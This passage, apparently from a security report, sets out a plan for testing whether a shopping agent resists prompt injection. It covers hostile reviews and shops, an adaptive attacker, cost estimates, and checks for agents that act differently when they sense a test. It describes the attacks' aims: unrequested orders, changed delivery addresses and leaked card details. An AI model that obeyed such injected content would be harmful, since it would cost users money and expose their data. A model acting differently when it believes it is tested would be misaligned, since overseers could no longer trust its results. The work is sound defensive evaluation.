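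But the tester would still be writing the rule that decides when to attack. Suppose a criminal's shop attacks only agents that reach the checkout with more than $200 of goods. Inserting attacks into an honest shop's pages can't reveal that rule, because the honest shop's server doesn't contain it. The tester would have to guess the rule first, and then could measure only how the agent responds to it.

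Changing the page locally keeps the attack away from other visitors, but an agent that follows the attack can still place a real order or send a real message. Testers therefore need to block the final request, as *ClawBench* did for ordinary tasks.

### A test plan for a shopping agent

Suppose a company claims that its agent resists injection while shopping. To test this, someone has to specify the agent, the attacker and the harm. Here the agent is the finished product with all its safeguards. One attacker can post reviews on an honest shop, and another runs their own shop. Harm means that the shop's records show an order the user didn't request, a changed delivery address, or disclosed card or login details.

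The costs below are rough estimates. Without faults, Kara and colleagues' agents used about 40,000 to 137,000 input tokens per task. At 100,000 tokens per run and $5 per million tokens, each run would cost $0.50. An agent that reasons at length could cost several times as much.

| Part | Amount of testing | Approximate cost | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 200 attacks and 200 clean versions, three runs each | $600 per release | Attack success rate and ordinary task success, compared with the last release |
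| Adaptive attacker | 100 scenarios, up to 50 tries and three confirming runs each | Up to $2,650, plus the attacking model | Share of scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 50 tries |
| Paired visits | 200 shops, one agent visit and three browser visits each | $100, plus a few days of review | Share of shops that treat the agent differently |
| Test-awareness checks | 50 attacks in two versions, 20 runs each | $1,000 | Change in attack success when signs of a test are removed |
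| Researchers' own hostile sites | 20 sites, 20 runs each | $200, plus perhaps 20 to 40 working days | Share of runs that end in harm |

The fixed attacks run on a self-hosted shop that starts in the same state each time, and they are meant to catch updates that make the agent worse. Even if none of the 200 attacks works, the true average success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 1.5%, and we would still know little about how well new attacks would work. The clean versions test whether the agent can still shop. In tests by Huang and colleagues, adaptive attacks lowered ordinary task success from 61.9% to 44.4%, so an attack can make the agent fail the user's task even when the attacker gains nothing.

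The attacks also need updating. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, records when each injection was detected in production, because attacks change over time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a stable set of security tasks for comparisons over time and adding a set of current ones. A tester could replace 50 of the 200 attacks every few months and report results for the old and new ones separately.

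The adaptive attacker works on the same self-hosted shop, knows how the defences work, and sees the agent's response after each try. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* set a limit of ten tries, which meant up to 1,800 search runs and 540 final runs per defence. With 50 tries per scenario, the results can also show whether further tries help the attacker. If the attacker succeeds in 30 of 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 22% to 40%.

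The report should name the attacking model as well as the number of tries, since weak attackers had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon. It could also state the attack budget as a sum of money. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's own environment as effectively secure if an agent can't break it for, say, $10,000. For a shopping agent, the limit should depend on how much a thief could gain.

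In the paired visits, the agent shops on live sites and stops before payment, while an ordinary browser follows the same steps before, during and after the agent's visit. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the tester has to include the basket and compare prices and images as well as text. The sample should include new, little-known shops. The result shows how much a recording of these shops would miss, but it isn't an attack success rate.

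The test-awareness checks keep each attack the same and change its surroundings. One version has a plausible order history and an ordinary shop name, while the other has an empty account and a name from a well-known benchmark. A further comparison could include telling the agent what the test is for, since OpenAI found that knowing the purpose mattered more than knowing it was a test. The attacks must sometimes work, because one that always fails can't show whether awareness helped. With 1,000 runs of each version and an attack success rate around 20%, the test would usually detect a difference of five percentage points if the runs were independent. Repeated runs of the same attack tend to give similar results, so the smallest detectable difference may be larger.

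With their own hostile shops, researchers can choose which visitors to attack, revise an attack after it fails, or wait until the checkout, none of which a local insertion allows. The agent visits from the same servers as customers' agents, using dummy accounts and a payment card with a small limit. The researchers keep the shops out of search engines and show strangers a harmless page. To bring the agent to a shop, they can insert a link into a real search page in the agent's browser, where nobody else will see it. They also have to block the agent from acting on any other site because of what agents did to real people and websites in this year's tests.

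These shops test the whole product against an attacker who controls the server, but they still can't show which visitors criminals choose to attack. They should come last because they take by far the most work. If the adaptive attacker has already succeeded in half of the scenarios within ten tries, the company's claim has failed, and there is little reason to spend a month building shops to confirm it.
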